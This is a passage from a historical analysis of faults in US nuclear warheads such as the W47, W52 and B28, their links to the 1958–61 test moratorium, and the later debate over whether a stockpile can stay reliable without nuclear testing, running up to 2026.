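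Los Alamos had already tested a safer primary for the B28, but developing one for the B43 took a long series of new tests. In this respect the B43 resembles the unidentified weapon that Los Alamos held back after discouraging hydronuclear results. That weapon, however, was delayed until well after testing resumed, whereas factories were apparently building B43s in April 1961. Either they were different weapons or the published lists omit a long break in production.

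The W44 was the warhead for ASROC, a rocket that ships fired at submarines. It reportedly went into production during the moratorium, in May 1961, and had the same safety and ageing problems as the B43. On 11 May 1962, a destroyer off San Diego fired an ASROC with a live W44, which exploded underwater in a test called Swordfish. The test was good evidence that a fairly new W44 would work when fired, but it did not show what would happen if a shipboard fire set off the explosive at one point, or how the warhead would perform several years later.

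The other three warheads entered the stockpile after testing had resumed. According to published lists, the W59 for the Minuteman I missile went into production in 1962, and the B57 bomb and the W50 for the Army's Pershing missile followed in 1963. These cases are more puzzling because by then Los Alamos knew about the B43 and could test again.

Los Alamos may have settled these designs before it understood the B43's problem and before it tested the detonation points that would have revealed the same fault. Or the warheads may have met the requirement in force when they entered service but failed the stricter one of 1968. Miller and colleagues gave no dates for the discoveries in these three warheads, so the published record does not show which explanation is right.

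Los Alamos certified a new one-point-safe primary for the B57 with a nuclear test. Miller and colleagues wrote only that the laboratory used the same solutions for the W44, W50 and W59 as for the B43.

The table below lists these cases, along with the B28 and W49 as examples from before the moratorium. The entry dates for the W52 and W45 come from Miller and colleagues, and most of the other dates come from published lists.

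| Warhead | Entered the stockpile | Fault | How Los Alamos or Livermore found it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B28 and W49 | 1958, before the moratorium | Doubts about performance when aged | Concern shared with the B43; test of an aged warhead | Revised maintenance |
| B43 | Spring 1961, during the moratorium | Not one-point safe under all conditions | Laboratory analysis in 1961, basis unpublished | Safer version after a long series of tests |
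| B43 | As above | Half the expected yield when aged | Nuclear test of an aged bomb | More tests and new maintenance procedures |
| W44 | Spring 1961, during the moratorium | Not one-point safe; doubts about ageing | Unpublished for safety; ageing concern shared with the B43 | Same as the B43 |
| W52 | April 1962, after the moratorium | Fraction of the expected yield with the new explosive | First nuclear test of the changed warhead | Redesign, tested within three months |
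| W45 | 1962, after the moratorium | Half the expected yield when aged | Nuclear test under aged conditions | Five tests, new yield values and changed maintenance |
| W45 | As above | Explosive deformed with age | Unpublished | Modified explosive and a nuclear test |
| W59 | 1962, after the moratorium | Not one-point safe; doubts about ageing | Unpublished for safety; ageing concern shared with the B43 | Same as the B43 |
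| B57 | 1963, after the moratorium | Not one-point safe; doubts about ageing | Unpublished for safety; ageing concern shared with the B43 | New primary and a nuclear test; maintenance as for the B43 |
| W50 | 1963, after the moratorium | Not one-point safe; doubts about ageing | Unpublished for safety; ageing concern shared with the B43 | Same as the B43 |

### How many designs had problems?

The American stockpile contained 18 warhead designs in 1958. During the moratorium the United States retired one and added seven, bringing the total to 24. Miller and colleagues reported that four of these 24 had problems that only more nuclear tests could resolve, as did five of the ten designs that entered the stockpile by 1964.

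Miller and colleagues did not say which designs made up these numbers, but the entry dates fit exactly if the B28 and W49 count as one design, as they do in their list. The group of four would then be the B28/W49, W47, B43 and W44, and the group of five would be the W52, W45, W59, B57 and W50. The table below shows how the problems were distributed on that reading. It leaves out the four designs added between 1964 and 1970 because the published count for them is unclear.

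| When the design entered the stockpile | Designs | Designs that needed more nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|
| By 1958, and still in service in 1961 | 17 | 1 |
| During the moratorium | 7 | 3 |
| After the moratorium, by 1964 | 10 | 5 |
| After 1970, by 1987 | 11 | 3 |

A warhead takes years to develop, and a design that entered service in 1962 had spent much of its development under the moratorium. So although the table shows no improvement once testing had resumed, it makes more sense to combine the second and third rows. Together they contain eight troubled designs out of 17, or 47 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for the designs added after 1970.

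That difference is weaker evidence against the moratorium than it looks. If both groups had the same underlying rate of problems, a gap at least this large in this direction would occur by chance about one time in four. But two of the three later cases are doubtful. Livermore knowingly fielded the W79, an artillery warhead, with a simpler design than the Army had wanted, and Los Alamos caught the W80's fault before deployment. If neither counts as a problem, the comparison is eight out of 17 against one out of 11, which would happen by chance only about one time in 24.

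Even this calculation wrongly treats the designs as independent. Six of the eight troubled designs shared the ageing problem, which was closer to one mistake than to six. By 1987, the laboratories had also had more time to find faults in the older warheads.

The tally counts only cases in which a design needed further nuclear tests, so it also leaves out some faults. It includes the B28 for ageing but not for its safety problem, which was repaired without a new nuclear test. It omits the W40, which reportedly had a one-point problem, and the W38, the missile warhead that nobody tested before its retirement. It also omits the W58, a later Polaris warhead, because Livermore corrected its corrosion using calculations and experience with another weapon.

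Miller and colleagues listed 15 designs with such problems from 1958 to 1987, about a third of those they considered. They wrote that a nuclear test had revealed the problem in three-quarters of these cases. Kidder reviewed much the same history that year in *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons* and counted 14 problem designs.

### Surprises when testing was continuous

The United States tested nuclear weapons every year after the moratorium, but its designers still made mistakes. The explosive in the W68 submarine warhead broke down and had to be replaced, as the W52's had been. Livermore was much better prepared than the W52's designers had been, because it had already tested a version with the more stable explosive while developing the warhead. It still tested one of the rebuilt warheads under simulated extreme conditions, and the yield fell further than the designers expected.

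The yield was still acceptable, but the Navy had to follow certain maintenance procedures closely. When the Navy asked to carry them out less often, Livermore advised against it, largely because of the test result. By 1987 Livermore still did not know whether the new explosive, other replacement parts or some combination had reduced the yield. Some of the original materials were no longer available because their suppliers had gone out of business.

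Livermore had a similar experience with the W84, the warhead for a ground-launched cruise missile. The laboratory took a warhead that had been deployed for a year, modified it slightly to imitate ageing, and fired it. The yield was lower than expected. The development version had last been tested for yield only three years earlier, and engineers had judged each change between the two versions harmless. None of the known changes explained the result. Livermore used another nuclear test to certify a fix and check that the warhead was not close to failing.

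The W80, a Los Alamos warhead for an air-launched cruise missile, is the closest comparison to the W52. It had performed well in earlier nuclear tests, and hydrodynamic experiments at low temperature had revealed no problems. When the warhead was ready for deployment, Los Alamos ran a final nuclear test at the lowest temperature it might encounter in service. The primary produced only a small fraction of its expected yield, too little to set off the second stage. The designers changed the warhead, repeated the cold test successfully and revised the production specifications before the W80 entered the stockpile.

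The W80's designers had far better computers than the W52's, and decades more test data. They were just as surprised by the failure, and in 1987 they still could not reproduce it by calculation from basic physics. But Los Alamos tested the W80 before handing it over, so the military never had to depend on the faulty version. Los Alamos had the same opportunity with the W52 in the autumn and winter of 1961.

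## What did weapon scientists conclude about nuclear testing from these failures?

Weapon scientists drew opposite conclusions. In the 1980s, managers at Livermore argued that warheads like the W47 and W52 proved that a stockpile could not stay reliable for long without nuclear tests. Ray Kidder, a physicist at the same laboratory, thought these cases were almost irrelevant to a stockpile of properly tested designs. Much of the public information about the faulty warheads came out during this argument, when both sides were advising Congress on a test ban.

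### A question from Congress

Jack Rosengren, a consultant, started the dispute in 1983 with an unclassified study, *Some Little-Publicized Difficulties with a Nuclear Freeze*. Citing past warhead faults, he argued that the United States would struggle to keep its stockpile reliable under a ban on underground tests. According to Kidder's *Evaluation of the 1983 Rosengren report* (1986), people often cited the study as evidence against a comprehensive ban. Rosengren defended it in November 1986, and Kidder replied in February 1987.

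By then Congress had to decide whether to restrict underground tests further than the existing 150-kiloton limit. *U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Owens, 1987) described a bill that would have denied money for any test above one kiloton. Feiveson, Paine and von Hippel (1987), in *A Low-Threshold Test Ban Is Feasible*, favoured a similar limit, but with about one larger test a year, of up to 15 kilotons, to check the stockpile. The Reagan administration wanted to keep testing for as long as the country depended on nuclear weapons.

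In March 1987 six members of Congress asked Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, to let Kidder, an internal critic, study whether past warhead problems showed a need for nuclear tests. Batzel agreed, but he also had George Miller, who ran the laboratory's weapons work, prepare a separate report giving management's view. Both reports are dated October 1987.

### Why Livermore's managers wanted to keep testing

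Miller and colleagues made an argument with five main steps:

1. Warheads that experts trusted have gone wrong. About a third of the designs deployed since 1958 needed further nuclear tests.
2. Nobody can test a warhead in every condition it might meet. A laboratory usually fires a design fewer than ten times during its development and service, and safety rules or enemy defences may change later.
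3. Designers therefore rely on judgement, which they gain by predicting the results of nuclear tests and finding out where they were wrong. Even repairs made without a nuclear test depend on this experience.
4. If testing stops, experienced people leave and the judgement fades, perhaps within three to five years.
5. Building new copies of old warheads does not solve the problem, because the copies are never exact and somebody has to judge whether the differences matter.

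They concluded that the laboratories could look after the stockpile without tests for a few years, but not for longer.

The W52 is good evidence for the first step, because its designers trusted a new explosive that, unknown to them, had made the warhead a dud. Miller and colleagues wrote that experienced designers in 1987 would still refuse to make such a change without a nuclear test.

But the W52 does not fit the fourth step. Los Alamos tested until October 1958 and was redesigning the warhead soon afterwards, so its designers' judgement had little time to fade. These experienced designers misjudged a major change. If anything, the case casts doubt on the reassurance that the first few years of a ban would be manageable.

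The W47's history is a strong argument against starting a test ban with unfinished warheads, but a much weaker one against a ban that starts with finished ones. Inspectors found the corroded safing devices without a nuclear test, but Livermore needed one to certify the replacement primary. Under a permanent ban, the laboratory might have had to keep fitting new devices as the old ones corroded. It was in this position because testing had stopped before it had a safe primary for the warhead.

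The evidence for fading judgement is thin. Miller and colleagues based their figure of three to five years on the moratorium, which lasted less than three. In *From the Archive* (2025), a reprint of their summary, the footnote for this claim cites testimony that two weapon scientists gave to a House subcommittee in 1985. Los Alamos did lose test specialists to other work, but the United States still resumed testing two weeks after the Soviet Union.

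### Kidder's reply

Kidder replied in *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans* that nobody had needed a nuclear test to find or correct the faults in the W56, W58 and W68. The W45, W47 and W52 had needed nuclear tests, he argued, because the laboratories had not tested them adequately before they entered the stockpile. He therefore saw none of the six as evidence that a thoroughly tested stockpile would become unreliable under a test ban.

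His October report, *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons*, covered the warheads the United States had in 1987. Kidder reviewed several classes of nuclear tests from the previous decade and found that they justified high confidence in these warheads. He also thought the designs were robust enough to trust newly built copies without testing them. He concluded that the 14 older designs that opponents of a test ban repeatedly cited had "little if any relevance" to this stockpile.

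Kidder thought the government needed to prepare for a test ban, so he recommended a separately funded "Readiness Program" and discussed how to keep the materials for rebuilding warheads available. This partly answered the fifth step of the managers' argument, since suppliers going out of business was one of their main reasons for doubting that anyone could make a faithful copy.

The two sides disagreed most directly about the W68. The rebuilt warhead gave an acceptable yield, so Kidder could reasonably say the Navy would have had a working weapon without the extra nuclear test. But the test also revealed an unexpected loss of yield, and without that result Livermore might have given the Navy worse maintenance advice.

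### Can anyone tell when a warhead has had enough tests?

The managers' main objection to Kidder was that there is no such thing as a "thoroughly tested" weapon. Kidder had already given a practical answer in his February reply to Rosengren, saying that if the stockpile did include weapons that had not been thoroughly tested, the laboratories should identify them and take corrective action.

This works only if someone can recognise the gap in testing before the warhead fails. If a failure is the only proof that testing was inadequate, then "adequately tested warheads do not fail" is true by definition and doesn't help anyone decide whether to accept a test ban. The published cases differ a lot in whether the gap could have been recognised beforehand.

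| Warhead | What the laboratory had not tested before deployment | Could a reviewer have noticed beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| W52 | The warhead with its new explosive | Yes, by comparing the design with the list of tests |
| W47 | The complete warhead with its safing device | Yes, but a test of a new warhead would not have revealed the later corrosion |
| W45 | The effect of ageing on its yield | Only by suspecting that ageing mattered more than the designers believed |
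| W84 | The production version, which differed slightly from the development version | Yes, but engineers had judged every known difference harmless |

Kidder's answer is convincing for the W52, because the missing test was obvious, but much less so for the W45, because the designers did not know what to look for.

The W84 was the managers' best example because its unexplained loss of yield was unrelated to the moratorium. A laboratory could respond by testing each production version once before a ban began, a reasonable extension of Kidder's advice, but those tests would not cover a copy built twenty years later.

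### How the argument shaped the evidence

Accounts differ on how many of these problems nuclear testing uncovered. Miller and colleagues wrote that testing had identified the problem in three-quarters of their 15 cases. Fetter (1992), an arms-control scholar who favoured a test ban, found only one case in which a nuclear test had discovered a problem in a stockpiled weapon. In the others, he wrote in *Reasons for Nuclear Testing*, tests had assessed problems that people already recognised as possible.

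Both figures have flaws. The managers' table lists problems that nuclear tests had "identified or evaluated", which is broader than problems that tests had discovered. Seven of the 15 designs also shared the ageing problem, so a few test results could account for many of the managers' cases. But Fetter's count seems too low, because the W45, B43 and W52 all gave results that surprised their designers.

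Fetter also found that two-thirds of the problems were design errors, all of which the laboratories had detected and resolved within four years of first production. Most were in warheads from the late 1950s. This supports Kidder, because it suggests that a design in service for many years has already been through its most dangerous period. It doesn't rule out a late ageing problem, such as the decomposing explosive in the W68.

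The managers' choice of cases favoured their argument for testing. They described problems that had led to nuclear tests after deployment. They acknowledged that the laboratories had fixed most stockpile problems without such tests, but the W58 was the only one of these they described in detail. Readers therefore know very little about the more numerous cases that might not support testing. Kidder discussed mostly the same cases as the managers, because he was answering the examples that his opponents had made famous.

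Secrecy made the accounts harder to check. Miller and colleagues published many facts for the first time, but they called one of their 15 weapons only "WXX" and said they could not discuss its safety problem in detail. A University of California advisory committee read classified material and agreed that confidence would have fallen without nuclear tests. It also rejected a claim that the laboratories had deliberately designed weapons that would need continued testing. The managers called this independent support, but the committee was only partly independent, because the university ran both laboratories and the committee had relied heavily on discussions with their weapon designers.

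Norris Bradbury, who directed Los Alamos during the moratorium, and Carson Mark, who led its theoretical work, disagreed with the managers. In a 1978 letter to President Jimmy Carter, they and the physicist Richard Garwin argued that inspection and non-nuclear testing had kept the stockpile working and could continue to do so.

The two sides agreed that the United States could have built warheads that depended less on testing. Miller and colleagues thought such warheads would generally be larger and heavier, and would need more expensive missiles to carry them. The Defense Department's ranked requirements put size and weight second, after nuclear safety, and operational reliability fourth. The department added endurance only in 1982, as an unranked, desirable goal. The need for nuclear tests therefore came partly from what the military had asked for.

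### Thirty years without a test

In 1997, five years after the last US nuclear test, senators discussing the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty had the managers' report entered in the record of a hearing (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 105-267*). The United States had signed the treaty in 1996, but the Senate voted against ratifying it in 1999.

In 2002 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed the technical questions. According to excerpts published by the Acronym Institute, it judged that the United States could remain confident in its existing stockpile under the treaty, as long as the weapons complex had enough money and spent it on the right work. A second committee reached a similar conclusion in 2012 and found that the laboratories' ability to manage without nuclear tests had improved more than the first committee had expected.

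The 2002 committee noted that a typical modern weapon has about 6,000 components, and that the treaty would restrict tests of only the primary and the second stage. Engineers could test everything else as often as they liked. They could operate a safing mechanism like the W47's without causing a nuclear explosion, so a test ban would not have stopped them from finding its corrosion. But the committee explicitly assumed that the stockpile would not depend on new nuclear designs that needed tests to prove they worked. The W47 and W52 were new designs, so the committee's reassurance would not have applied to them.

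The government followed similar reasoning in 2007, when it chose a design for a proposed "reliable replacement warhead" that it had agreed to field without a nuclear test. Hafemeister explained in *How Much Warhead Reliability Is Enough* that Livermore won with a cautious, already tested design, while the more inventive Los Alamos design was untested. Planners were also willing to accept a heavier warhead to gain reliability, which the Navy could not easily have done with Polaris. Congress later stopped funding the project.

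Today the directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia assess the stockpile every year and report whether they see a technical reason for a nuclear test. They have found none for decades, according to senators quoted in *Hirono, Colleagues Demand Trump Administration Reverse Course on Nuclear Weapons Testing*, from Senator Hirono's office. George Miller, the lead author of the 1987 report, directed Livermore from 2006 to 2011.

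This record is strong evidence against the prediction that the laboratories could manage for only a few years. They have had far better computers than Miller expected, and experiments that use plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Still, an annual assessment shows that experts are confident, as the W52's designers were, and Fetter warned that this doesn't show the weapons are reliable. Fetter suggested that scientists might even grow more confident without tests, because no result could prove them wrong.

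### The argument over new tests in 2025 and 2026

On 29 October 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a resumption of testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. He gave foreign testing as the reason, not a faulty American warhead. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) noted that the stockpile's latest certification had come only a few weeks earlier. On 2 November Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests would be "non-critical explosions", which CISAC's *Resumed U.S. Nuclear Testing* interpreted as experiments with no nuclear yield.

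Officials still express confidence in the weapons. Admiral Richard Correll, the nominee to command US nuclear forces, told senators he supported the 2025–2026 certification, according to Navy Times' *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* (2026). In May 2026, TASS reported, Wright told a Senate committee that the laboratory leaders had again certified the stockpile without explosive tests. He added that the president might have "other reasons" for ordering a test.

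The other main reason is suspected foreign testing. The State Department has concluded that Russia carried out very small nuclear tests, and in February 2026 one of its officials said China had too. In August, an assistant secretary of state argued that the suspected Chinese tests justified American preparations, Salem (2026) reported in *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*. These tests may resemble the hydronuclear experiments that Eisenhower approved in 1960. He allowed up to one pound of nuclear yield, but the United States now interprets the test ban treaty as allowing none, so some of the Los Alamos experiments would break the standard it applies to Russia and China.

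On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons complex, detonated chemical explosives underground in Nevada. NNSA (2026) said the experiment was meant to improve the detection of small nuclear explosions. Trevithick (2026) reports in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that it imitated a nuclear test in a cavity that muffles the shock.

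A test meant as a political signal could happen much sooner than one meant to answer a difficult technical question. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) reported that an underground nuclear test would take 24 to 36 months to prepare, but a simple one would take only six to ten months.

The moratorium warheads play a small part in the current debate. *America Must Prepare to Test Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2025) bases its case on deterrence. The 1987 summary that *From the Archive* reprinted in October 2025 contains the claim that skills faded during the moratorium, but its examples of unreliable warheads are the W68 and W84. In the same journal, Scheber (2025) argued that designers' skills have atrophied and that they depend too much on computer simulation. He proposed more experiments and prototype warheads, which need not involve nuclear explosions.

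The W52 is most relevant to the new warheads that the laboratories are developing. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* reported analysts' concerns that new designs could lead to demands for explosive testing. The Heritage Foundation's *The Necessity of Testing Our Nuclear Weapons* already makes this demand, comparing an untested warhead to a new Cadillac that nobody has driven. The comparison is fair for a warhead with an untested primary or a major change of explosive, but misleading for one that reuses a nuclear design the laboratories tested before 1992.

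## How far did competition put schedules ahead of verification?

One explanation for the faulty warheads is competition. On this view, American officials were so anxious to keep up with the Soviet Union, and the services and laboratories were so anxious to keep up with each other, that they fielded weapons nobody had verified.

Only the W47 comes close to being a warhead that officials knew was doubtful but deployed anyway to meet a deadline, and even then they believed they had dealt with the problem. Competition probably did more harm indirectly, because it led to deadlines and size requirements for new weapons that left designers little chance to find their mistakes.

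### Six cases, four questions

"No sign" in the table below means published accounts mention no such discussion. This is weak evidence, because much of the internal correspondence is still secret.

| Case | Did designers know of the flaw at fielding? | Could they have checked? | Did officials consider delay? | What did they do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W47, unsafe primary | Yes | They had, and it failed; the halt prevented tests of a replacement | No sign | Added a safing device and met the date |
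| W47, corroding device | No | Partly, by storing and operating sample devices | No sign | Tried to repair it, then replaced the primary |
| B28, unsafe primary | No | Yes, by testing other detonation points before the halt | Not before fielding, as far as is known | Restricted the bombs, ran experiments and retrofitted them |
| Unidentified Los Alamos weapon | Yes, before production | Yes, with hydronuclear experiments | Yes | Held it back until after testing resumed |
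| W52, weak explosive | No | Yes, from September 1961 | No sign | Fielded it untested, then redesigned it |
| W45 and B43, loss of yield with age | No | Only with a nuclear test that imitated ageing | No sign | Tested aged warheads and changed the maintenance |

In four of the six cases, the designers did not know about the flaw when the warhead entered service, so they could not have chosen to put the schedule ahead of fixing it. A tight schedule can, however, make flaws harder to notice.

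### Evidence that the date came first

In December 1957, the Defense Department chose October 1960 as the date for Polaris, when it still expected that Livermore could test the warhead. Eisenhower halted testing ten months later. There is no sign that anyone then asked whether the date should move, even though the W47's primary had just failed its safety test. Livermore looked for and found a remedy that would fit the schedule.

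The Navy was in a hurry to field a missile submarine. In 1957 Admiral Burke declared that it would have one operational in three years, according to Robert Work, a deputy secretary of defense in the 2010s whose remarks the Department of War reported. Only five of the first 17 Polaris flights went as planned. Work thought such a record would probably get a programme cancelled today, but said nobody considered cancelling Polaris then.

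The missile was rushed just as much as the warhead, but after those failed flights the Navy could change something and fly another. Livermore could not do this with the primary. So the rush alone did not leave the Navy with a hidden fault in its warheads, but it was much more dangerous for a component that engineers could no longer test.

The usual way of planning weapons also favoured workarounds. In 1961 Sandia Corporation described, with approval, an approach in which planners first set the operational requirements and engineers then developed "adequately safe" weapons to meet them. Under this approach, planners would rarely change a requirement because of a safety problem, and engineers would instead look for another way to meet it. The W47's safety device met the safety requirement without adding much weight or delaying the submarine, but it turned out to make the warhead less reliable.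 The Defense Department later ranked its requirements in the same order of priority.

Thorn and Westervelt wrote that after the alarm of June 1959, Los Alamos had "only two responsible courses of action", to redesign the weapons or to add mechanical safing. They did not mention withdrawing the weapons, perhaps because a laboratory had no authority to do so. The Joint Chiefs were in a better position to propose withdrawal, but they asked for tests. The State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, a catalogue of official documents, lists letters from the late summer of 1959 on the chiefs' concerns about weapon safety, a longer moratorium and the need for testing. In another listed letter, an official passed on the chiefs' views and added his own recommendation to resume underground tests. None of these entries mentions slowing deployment, but each is only a line or two long.

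Factories sped up during the moratorium, but this is weaker evidence that competition put schedules ahead of verification than it first appears. According to Thorn and Westervelt, the doubtful designs went into production because people believed they were safe. Officials do not seem to have added any checks on new designs to make up for the missing tests, which is stronger evidence.

### Evidence that it did not

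The B28 is the best counterexample. Miller and colleagues support the later accounts of its grounding and add that the grounding came "at a time of high international tension", when the Soviet Union was pressing the Western powers to leave Berlin. If commanders had cared only about staying ahead, they would have kept the bombs flying, especially since Los Alamos had not yet proved that anything was wrong with them.

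Officials had made similar choices before. In early 1958, in what Stevens remembered as "the crisis mood of the sputnik era", engineers dropped the warhead planned for the first long-range missiles because tests had indicated safety problems. That August, General Starbird told the laboratories to postpone production where necessary to fit in more tests before the halt. Los Alamos later held back a weapon that was about to enter production.

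The W52 doesn't fit the claim well either, because Los Alamos skipped a test it was free to carry out, apparently out of confidence in the redesign. The Army may also have been pressing for delivery, but Miller and colleagues do not mention any such pressure.

Competition could also be a reason to take safety seriously. Sandia Corporation rejected the idea that more safety always meant less military capability, and pointed out that a safer weapon might allow a higher state of readiness. The B28 had just demonstrated this. A bomb that was too unsafe to fly was of little use in an arms race, so Strategic Air Command had its own reasons to want the primary repaired.

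### Which cause mattered most?

Schedule pressure, the test halt, gaps in physical knowledge and the demand for small warheads all contributed, but to different faults.

| Cause | What it helps explain | What it does not explain |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule pressure | Why Livermore fielded the W47 with a device instead of waiting for a safer primary | Why the B28's safety tests were misleading |
| Test halt | Why Livermore had no safe primary for the W47, and why Los Alamos redesigned the W52 without a nuclear test | Why the W47's device corroded, or why the W52 was still untested in April 1962 |
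| Gaps in physical knowledge | The errors in the B28, W52, W45 and B43 | Why the Navy deployed the W47 after its primary had failed a safety test |
| Demand for small size | Why designers gave up separate parts, and why Polaris could not easily take a heavier warhead | Why Los Alamos did not test the W52 when it could |

Gaps in knowledge explain more of the faults than any other cause. If designers in 1958 had been able to calculate a one-point detonation and the effects of new explosives and ageing, they would have avoided almost every fault in the table of cases except the W47's corrosion, which better chemistry might have predicted. Every new technology has such gaps, and engineers normally close them by testing. Because the moratorium halted testing, designers had to work around the gaps or guess.

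The test moratorium and the deployment schedule together led the Navy to depend on the W47's safing device. Livermore could probably have developed a safer primary by 1960 if testing had continued, or waited for testing to resume if the deployment date had been later. In either case, the Navy might never have depended on the device.

The demand for small size is harder to separate from competition. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) credits competition between Los Alamos and Livermore with the reductions in size and weight that let thermonuclear weapons fit on submarine missiles. Competition may therefore share some responsibility for flaws attributed to compact designs, although any country that wanted missiles on submarines would have wanted light warheads.

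Some restraint remained despite the schedule pressure. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the Secretary of Defense formally requested the earlier Polaris warhead only after successful tests in Nevada had supported the design, so he was not relying on Teller's promise alone. Those tests evidently did not settle whether the primary was one-point safe, since it failed a year later.

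### Did the laboratories' rivalry hide faults or expose them?

Competition might lead two laboratories to catch each other's mistakes, or to conceal their own to avoid losing work. According to the National Academies, founding Livermore reduced the risk of "groupthink or blind spots" among designers. Before 1992, however, the laboratories reviewed each other's work less often and less formally than they do today, and mainly after a nuclear test had failed. By halting nuclear tests, the moratorium also removed the usual occasion for these reviews.

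Published accounts do not credit the rival laboratory with finding any of the faults in the table. Los Alamos found the problems with the B28 and W52, Livermore found the W47's unsafe primary, and each laboratory found the ageing problem in its own weapon. One reason may be the informal rule against duplication that Francis described in *Warhead politics*. If Livermore was not working on a version of the B28, it had no primary of its own to compare with the one Los Alamos had tested.

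The rival laboratories sometimes challenged each other. Carson Mark of Los Alamos doubted Teller's yield forecast for Polaris, a reasonable objection that had no effect. In a famous later case cited by the National Academies, Los Alamos showed that a bomb-powered X-ray laser Livermore was developing would not work. A person quoted in Washington Monthly said that the way to find out what was wrong with a facility at Los Alamos was to ask Livermore.

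There is no good evidence of concealment either. Osborne and Sayer reported a fault based on only a crude calculation, even though doing so embarrassed their own laboratory and benefited its competitor. Rivalry affected what the laboratories promised more than what they later admitted. The National Academies found that independent teams are valuable when they apply different methods to common problems. In 1958 the laboratories used different methods but seldom worked on the same problem.

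### What research on accidents adds

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the history of American nuclear forces to compare two theories. According to high reliability theory, organisations can run dangerous technologies safely if their leaders make safety a priority, provide backups and learn from mistakes. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the other, normal accident theory, in which complex and tightly connected systems eventually fail in ways nobody foresaw, and extra safety devices can themselves cause failures. Sagan found so many close calls that he thought Perrow's theory was the better guide.

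Sagan mainly studied how the military operated its bombers, missiles and warning systems, not how laboratories designed warheads. One of his examples was a B-52 that crashed near Thule, Greenland, in 1968 while monitoring the radar base there as a backup in case an attack cut off communications. He argued that an accident involving the backup bomber could have made commanders think the base was under attack.

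The W47 was a less frightening example of the same problem, in which Livermore added a part to prevent one kind of failure and the part caused another. Sagan's argument is a good reason to treat a safety device as a new source of trouble and to study it as carefully as the problem it solves, though the designers could not have used the argument to predict that the device would corrode.

The B28 case fits high reliability theory better. Designers found an error in their own work and reported it within eight months of the halt in testing, and the armed forces responded immediately. Sagan thought that organisations often learn badly from near-accidents because the people involved have reasons to play them down. Los Alamos did not play this error down, possibly because it had not yet led to an accident for which anyone could be blamed.

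Competition is not the only reason an organisation might leave a known hazard in place, since this also happened later, when testing was legal and there was no Polaris deadline. Stevens's history of weapon safety records that in autumn 1974 Sandia questioned the safety of bombs on quick-reaction alert. According to Schlosser's *Command and Control*, for years officials resisted the expense and inconvenience of changing older weapons, and some of the most worrying stayed on alert until 1990.

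Miller and colleagues worried about more direct pressure. They wrote that if responsible scientists refused to certify a rebuilt warhead, somebody might find others who would. They compared this to the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, when managers approved the launch after engineers had objected. Nothing similar appears in the published history of the W47 or W52. The designers seem to have trusted both warheads, so more freedom to object would not have helped. But a laboratory would probably leave an overruled objection out of a report to Congress.

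### If deployment had paused as well

If the United States had refused to field new designs during the moratorium, seven would have had to wait. Three of them, probably the W47, B43 and W44, later needed more nuclear tests to resolve their problems, so the refusal would have kept them out of service until the laboratories could test them. Delaying the other four would have had no known benefit.

The pause would have missed the B28, because it was already in service, and the W52, because it arrived after the moratorium. A better rule would have required a nuclear test after any major change to a warhead's nuclear design, whatever the date. That rule would have stopped the W52 and forced the government to decide openly whether a weapon such as Polaris was important enough for an exception.

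Pausing all production would have been a much greater sacrifice, because the country would have given up most of the weapons it built from 1959 to 1961, including many of older, simpler types that nobody doubted. Eisenhower could hardly have agreed to that without a similar Soviet pause, and checking one would have required inspectors in weapon factories, whereas at least some nuclear tests could be detected from abroad. The Joint Chiefs, who already disliked the moratorium, would also have had a much stronger case for ending it.

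The narrow version is more useful for thinking about dangerous technologies in general. If a government stops tests but keeps the delivery dates, people may rely on products that engineers have examined less than before. The government can avoid this by making delivery depend on the evidence that the tests would have provided.

### If Polaris had come later

Polaris was originally planned to enter service in 1963. Testing resumed in September 1961, so keeping that date would have given Livermore at least fifteen months to develop and certify a safer primary. That would probably have been enough, since Los Alamos redesigned and tested the W52 within three months, although the B43 showed that some primaries needed a long series of tests. The original date would have worked out well partly by luck, because nobody in 1958 knew when testing would resume.

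Waiting to verify the warheads would have left submarines without usable missiles. Under the accelerated plan, the Navy would have had about five boats by early 1962, carrying 80 missiles in total. That was less than half a per cent of the weapons in the 1961 stockpile, but these missiles were among the hardest for the Soviet Union to destroy in a surprise attack.

Officials had reason to think the timing mattered. The Gaither Panel advised Eisenhower in November 1957 that the American position relative to the Soviet Union would be strongest in the next two to three years, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*. A delay starting in late 1960 would have come just as the panel expected the advantage to shrink. In hindsight the danger was smaller, since by September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 intercontinental missile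 launchers.

The first safing devices had had little time to corrode by 1961, so a delay would probably have kept mostly working warheads out of service that year but prevented many duds in the mid-1960s.

The Navy could instead have deployed the W47 with its device in 1960, treated it as temporary, and asked Livermore for a safer primary as soon as testing resumed. This would have kept the deployment date and probably avoided the worst years of corrosion. But it would have meant paying to replace warheads that still appeared to work, which is hard to justify when the designers have every confidence in them.

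### If testing had continued

Continued testing would have helped the W47 most. Livermore could have tried safer primaries one after another, as both laboratories did with other designs in autumn 1958, and then fired the best one at full yield. Los Alamos would probably have tested the W52 with its new explosive before production.

The benefit for the B28 is less certain. With another test series to prepare, Osborne and Sayer's group might have taken longer to review old results and notice the problem, while factories kept producing the unsafe version. But once they noticed it, they could have settled the question in weeks instead of waiting for Eisenhower to approve the hydronuclear experiments.

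Continued testing would have caused political damage and, in the atmosphere, more fallout. The National Security Archive lists world opinion, pressure from allies and concern about the spread of nuclear weapons among the influences on American policy. It counts 231 American, Soviet and British tests between 1953 and 1958. At that average rate, the three countries would have carried out about 110 more during the 34 months of the moratorium, and Soviet designers would have learned from theirs. The known benefits of continued testing would have been fewer duds, an earlier repair for one bomb and earlier delivery of one delayed weapon.

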